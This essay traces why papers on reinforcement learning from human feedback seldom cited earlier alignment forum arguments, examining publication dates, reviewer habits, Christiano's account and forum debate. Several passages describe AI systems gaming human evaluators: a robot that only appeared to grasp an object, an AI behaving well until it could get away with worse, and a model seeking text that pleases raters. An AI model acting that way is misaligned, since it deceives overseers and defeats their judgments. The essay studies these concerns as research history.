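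The study suggests that setting aside the larger questions, as DeepMind's agenda had done openly in 2018, became normal in the work that built on RLHF. A 2023 OpenAI paper it quotes assumes that researchers need not solve hard philosophical questions about values before aligning a superhuman research model. The study has no comparison group of forum posts, so it cannot show that forum writers defined values any better. It also did not examine whether papers dealt with human error.

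Forum posts and papers also differed in subject. In *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Kirchner and colleagues grouped 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 preprints by how similar their text was. Theoretical work on value alignment tended to appear on the forum, and applied work in the preprints. Similar wording does not show who influenced whom, and the study has few preprints from after 2019, when OpenAI and Anthropic wrote most of the papers discussed here.

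Many alignment researchers were writing mainly for each other. According to *Unintentional AI safety research*, a forum post about searching general AI research for work useful to safety, "about half" of respondents to a 2022 survey called the Alignment Forum their main platform for sharing research. The post also notes that 15,920 people submitted papers to the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2019. Most of them had probably never read the forum, so a link to it would have meant little to them.

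Yet *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, treats web forums and research papers as parts of a single community, along with forecasting and prize competitions. It describes how the community maintains itself and does not count citations. Ahmed also co-wrote the study of 94 papers, so the two studies are not fully independent. The 2024 paper's description fits the RLHF papers well, because Christiano, Leike and Irving could each have asked a colleague who knew the forum arguments.

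A study of co-authorship would therefore have missed the gap. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) is such a study, on the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. It examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83% of co-authorships stayed within one field, while about 5% of papers supplied more than 85% of the links between the two. It left out preprints, which would exclude eight of the thirteen papers here. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citations because citations are a noisy sign of whether researchers have taken in an idea. The RLHF papers illustrate the problem with both measures, since shared authors carried ideas between the two literatures without citing them.

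### Dates, reviewers and missing self-citations

Publication dates are the weakest explanation for the gap. The 2017 paper predates Armstrong's post, and DeepMind's agenda predates Dai's posts and the second part of the 2018 essay series. But if dates were the main cause, the arguments would have appeared in reference lists from 2019 onward, and they did not.

A post's age may also have affected whether papers cited it. Where their dates are known, the forum posts that the papers cite were at most about three years old when cited. Christiano's essay on human error was recent enough in 2017, but by 2022 it was more than six years old. People on a forum mostly discuss what is new, so an old argument may be forgotten unless somebody writes it up as a paper. This is only a guess, since there are so few citations.

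Reviewers' dislike of blogs does not seem to explain the gap. If it did, preprints should cite more forum writing than peer-reviewed papers do. But five of the eight papers that stayed preprints cite no forum posts or personal essays, while the papers on InstructGPT and overoptimization passed peer review and cite three between them. Shah and colleagues' paper on learning biases, published at a major conference in 2019, cites Christiano's essay. The NeurIPS reviews of OpenAI's 2020 summarization paper contain no complaint about informal sources, though the paper cited none. Researchers may still avoid such sources out of habit or because they expect objections.

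That habit may reflect what machine learning researchers think of the forums. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many academics long considered alignment a fringe subject. It cites a forum post by David Krueger, a co-author of DeepMind's agenda, who warned that some claims on LessWrong make established researchers think its members are ignorant and overconfident. An author who wanted these researchers to take RLHF seriously had a reason to leave LessWrong out of the references.

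Company review may have influenced what researchers admitted in their papers, but it cannot explain why the earlier papers left out the forums. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications and commented mostly on appearances. But according to the article, AI companies tightened their publication rules around 2022, the year OpenAI's researchers began citing forum posts.

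Christiano co-wrote seven of the thirteen papers, and none of the seven cites his early essays. He may have seen no need to cite himself, but only one of the other six papers cites any of the essays, so his co-authorship made little difference. He also did not avoid citing his own forum work on principle, since InstructGPT, which he co-wrote, cites the report on eliciting latent knowledge.

Shared authorship helps explain the restatements. In the amplification paper's one sentence on human error, Christiano is repeating his own point, and he may not have thought it needed a source. For Ibarz and Bai, who were not repeating themselves, independent discovery is at least as likely, because they saw their own labelers making these mistakes.

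Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) remark in *AI safety*, a statistical survey of the field's literature, that much interesting work appears only in blogs and their comment sections. They think this makes ideas harder to share and "reinventing more likely". They do not measure this, but the RLHF papers' treatment of labeler error fits it well.

Admitting a weakness is also common in alignment papers, so a restatement is weak evidence that the authors had read the forums. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten alignment papers, four of them on RLHF, and found a substantive discussion of limitations in nine. None of the ten cited an independent check of its main claim. A single person coded this small pilot, and the true share of alignment papers with such a discussion could be from about 60% to 98%.

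### Did narrower goals make the arguments irrelevant?

If researchers ignored the arguments because their own goals were modest, they should have engaged with them more as the tasks became broader. To some extent they did. The 2017 paper, on robots and Atari games, left out the argument about human error, while the papers on assistants restated it or set it aside. DeepMind's agenda, the most ambitious of the early papers, also cited the most forum writing.

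This explanation works best for the last two rows of the table of arguments. Whether a capable system must pursue goals, and whether an uncertain machine would keep deferring, made no practical difference to a model that summarized Reddit posts, so researchers had no reason to discuss these questions.

The narrowness of the tasks is a weak explanation for the missing citations on human error. The robot that only appeared to grasp an object and the summarizer that copied whole sentences both had narrow tasks, and people's judgments still rewarded the wrong behavior. The researchers noticed the problem, described it, and corrected it. They could have added one line citing an essay that predicted this kind of trouble. A narrow task made the problem easier to fix, which is a good reason not to solve it in general, but it doesn't justify leaving out the source.

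The explanation also doesn't account for Anthropic's papers, which cite no forum posts even though the assistants they describe accepted almost any request. We can say only that Askell and colleagues acknowledged the larger questions and chose to start with current systems.

### Disagreement, or a different order of work?

Researchers who thought the arguments were wrong might be expected to answer them. DeepMind's agenda does this for agent foundations, MIRI's theoretical research, by explaining why its authors expected that research to be of little direct help. The other papers contain no such answer, so their authors' opinions have to come from interviews and forum posts.

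Christiano did disagree with much of the forum. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, recorded in August 2019, he was more optimistic than MIRI's researchers about what advanced AI would do to society. This was partly because he thought any single problem was unlikely to reduce the future's expected value by a tenth, and that people would have several chances to avoid disaster even if one safeguard failed. But this disagreement was about how likely a catastrophe is, so he could still believe, as he had written in 2015, that nobody has an adequate model of human mistakes.

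Christiano gave his fullest explanation later, in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), where he defended his work of 2017 to 2020 against forum critics. He had believed since 2015 that the simplest plausible approach to alignment was to have people evaluate an AI's actions and to train it to favor the ones they rated highly. He contrasted this with trying to write down the human utility function. He also expected simple versions of the approach to run into trouble and perhaps fail completely, because consequences are hard to evaluate and an AI might behave well only until it could get away with something worse.

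Before 2017, he recalled, most machine learning researchers he spoke to, and many in alignment, were not interested in these difficulties. They thought that training on human evaluations would be too expensive to work. They were not persuaded by claims that RLHF would fail to solve some speculative problem when nobody had built RLHF or seen the problem. So he set out to build it, partly so that people would work on its flaws.

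Christiano considered using simulated feedback for the first project, but Amodei, his manager, convinced him that real human feedback would be more compelling. He hoped to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018 and have a prototype of amplification running on them by the end of that year. Both took about two and a half times as long as he expected.

This account explains the reference lists better than simple disagreement does. If the 2017 paper was meant to persuade skeptics that human feedback was affordable, an argument about what would go wrong with unlimited data would have distracted from that purpose. The account also fits the amplification paper, which mentions the problem of human error and then offers a way around it, and later papers, which tended to discuss labelers' mistakes only after finding some.

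Christiano's account calls for some caution because he wrote the post years afterwards, in reply to people who thought his work had done harm, and people tend to remember their plans as more orderly than they were. His 2015 and 2016 essays do support his main point, since they recommend learning from users as work researchers could start immediately. But the account covers only one author, and a plan to persuade skeptics in 2017 does not explain why the argument still appeared without a citation to its source in 2022, when hardly anyone doubted that RLHF worked.

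It also takes a more dismissive view of earlier alignment research. Christiano thought that much of this research addressed problems RLHF already solved, rather than the ways RLHF really fails, and would be necessary only if human feedback proved prohibitively expensive. One commenter asked which work he meant. The question was fair, because his own essay on human error does not fit the description. Its argument assumes unlimited data, so it would hold even if feedback were free.

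The explanation for the gap varies from case to case. The papers' narrow goals explain why arguments about goal-directed systems and deference are missing, and the order of Christiano's work explains the early silence about human error. For the later papers, habit seems the most likely cause. By then RLHF had its own literature, so authors could cite the 2017 paper, the agenda and the amplification paper without going back to earlier sources.

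### How forum writers received RLHF

Information moved much more easily from the papers to the forums. Forum posts announced DeepMind's agenda and the overoptimization study, and Leike and Christiano answered some of the readers' questions about the agenda in the comments.

But the forum writers did not press their own arguments very hard, and some, like the researchers, failed to connect them with the papers. Shah, for example, reviewed the agenda without raising the objections he had just reprinted.

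By 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out, forum critics were instead asking whether RLHF had done harm by making AI more useful. In the longest exchange under Christiano's post, one commenter argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had attracted roughly $10 billion of additional investment in AI.

Christiano thought that most of the excitement came from a free and convenient chat interface, released when people had not noticed how good language models had become. He expected that training on well-written example conversations, without RLHF, would have had much the same effect. He and the commenter disagreed partly because the commenter meant all investment in AI, which they put at $200 billion to $500 billion for the year. Once this was clear, Christiano accepted that an increase of $10 billion was plausible.

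Christiano and the commenter agreed that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed very advanced AI, but disagreed about how long. Christiano guessed one to four weeks, while the commenter guessed closer to eight to sixteen. The commenter later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot as evidence that RLHF mattered commercially, because it had behaved erratically and they believed it had been trained without RLHF. Others replied that Microsoft might just have used poor data.

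Another group of critics thought RLHF made models less safe than models that only predict text. One commenter liked that a predictive model's output reflects the world its training data came from, and worried that RLHF distorts this in ways nobody understands. Christiano answered that almost all the changes they described also appear when researchers fine-tune a model on human-written examples. A third person added that a well-known forum post on the subject had studied a model trained that way, without RLHF.

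In the same reply, Christiano conceded one danger that does come from RLHF. A model trained to please its evaluators will probably look for whatever they rate highly, which in an extreme case could be text that drives people insane. This is close to Dai's argument about human judgment, and much blunter than anything in the papers Christiano had co-written. He raised it during a discussion about something else.

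Some readers accepted RLHF but questioned who should work on it. In another forum discussion, one suggested that companies would develop the method anyway to sell products, so safety researchers should concentrate on the problems it would leave unsolved. The reader added that they had not thought about it enough to hold this view. Christiano agreed that others would have developed RLHF eventually, but thought that having it early made the remaining problems easier to study.

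### Posts or papers?

Forum writers also argued about whether to publish papers. In a 2023 LessWrong post that Transformer describes, Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding machine learning venues. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write such papers, did not want to, and were too busy.

Slow publication was another reason for the gap. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, told the publication Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in the rest of the world. Preprints avoid most of that delay but still take time to write.

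The first of Krueger's reasons is stronger than it may seem. Christiano did not need a conference to reach OpenAI's RLHF team, because he was on it or led it for several years. But personal contact does not reach researchers outside the team. According to the same article, some of the field's newer researchers have had the opposite problem. It reports complaints from specialists in language processing that people trained in the safety community "reinvent" established methods because they seldom engage with mainstream venues.

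Readers on each side also expect different kinds of writing. When somebody posted the abstract and introduction of *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* on LessWrong, none of the three commenters discussed whether the paper was right about their community. One called the text hard to read and could not find its main point, another proposed reformatting abstracts to make them easier to read, and the third was the poster, who explained that someone else had written the paper.

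A post could become a paper fairly quickly. Garrabrant's taxonomy and Armstrong's argument each became a preprint in less than three months, with a co-author's help. Armstrong's paper took another year to reach a conference, but a referee's objections made its claims more cautious.
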